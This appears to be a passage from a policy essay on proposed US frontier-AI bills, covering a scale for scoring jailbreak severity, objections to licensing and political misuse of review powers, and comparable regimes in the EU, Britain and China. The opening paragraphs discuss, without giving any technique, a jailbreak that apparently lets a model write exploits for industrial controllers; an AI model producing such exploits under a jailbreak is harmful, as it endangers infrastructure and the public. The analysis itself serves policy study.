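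This jailbreak is minor by a simple average of its scores but serious by its worst one, and the published outline doesn't explain how to combine them. The outline also has no criterion for the damage an attack could do, so a controller in a water plant counts the same as one in a vending machine. Anthropic does list attacks on power grids and banks as examples of the most severe class, for which it promises to start deploying mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. That suggests the company would consider consequences anyway, but others applying the four criteria might not.

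The scores can also change even if the jailbreak stays the same. If the researcher posts the prompts on a forum, the discoverability score jumps. If an open-weight model can write the same exploit six months later, the capability gain score falls, even though the plants are no safer.

For now, developers would apply the scale themselves to decide how quickly to respond. Anthropic also hopes it will help governments, which have no agreed standard for when to act. Companies have a reason to score their own products low and their rivals' products high. Under the bills, the independent testers or the government evaluators could do the scoring instead. They would have to repeat the comparison with weaker models, because in June Anthropic supplied both the test results and their interpretation.

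### Objections and replies

Trump's main objection is that regulation would slow American companies while China catches up. Raschka's December comparison put the best open model about three months behind the best public closed one, so a 30-day review could erase a third of that lead in released products. It would shorten the research lead much less, because a developer can keep training its next model during the review. The objection is stronger against the SAFE AI Act, which covers companies' internal models.

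Amodei replies that tighter controls on chips would preserve the lead and so leave room for caution. In an outline of possible legislation on November 30, he proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. InfoCom reports that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January to improve security and alignment. This shows that a leading company thinks it can accept some delay, though a law would have the advantage of making its American rivals wait too.

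Licensing raises a slightly different worry about incumbents than the companies' own proposals do. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) cites a paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, that warns of capture and "regulatory moats". The article also reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act. The bill's spending tiers ease part of this worry by keeping the heaviest duties off small developers, but waiting for approval still hurts a newcomer with one model more than a company that can sell its older models in the meantime.

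Companies can also use legislation to weaken the government's power. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. That fits badly with Anthropic's June request for a power to block releases. Amodei's November outline, which again includes such a power, is closer to that request.

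The hardest objection is that the new powers could be misused for political ends. All three bills give them to the department that sent the June letter. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the under secretary's post in a single line of its definitions and has the commerce secretary fill it. A secretary who wanted to punish a company could appoint a compliant official.

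Published standards, a right to go to court, and outside testers whose findings a secretary could reject only by giving reasons would all make licensing powers harder to misuse. The rule for what happens when officials do nothing matters as much. Under the MONITOR Act's approval system, a regulator could hurt a developer simply by not answering. Gottheimer and Lawler's deadline prevents this, but it has the drawback Khan identified in OpenAI's similar plan, which is that developers face the least constraint when testers are most overloaded. Letting a court order a late regulator to decide would be a better safeguard than allowing the model's release by default. Still, the administration could already misuse its export powers in June, with less to restrain it than any of these bills would provide.

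### Powers abroad

Other governments have parts of such a regime. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus on having developers write and publish safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Act goes further and lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the European market, whatever country the model comes from. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers.

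The closest foreign equivalent of the is-informed letter is in European and British export law, which lets authorities notify an exporter that an unlisted item needs a license because of a suspected military or weapons use. These provisions target particular uses and destinations, much like the American rule that Lutnick stretched to apply worldwide.

China controls both the domestic release of AI models and the export of technology. Companies generally need a security assessment and a government filing before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and the review covers political content as well as safety. China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, China added personalized recommendation technology to those that require a license,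 which gave it a say in the sale.
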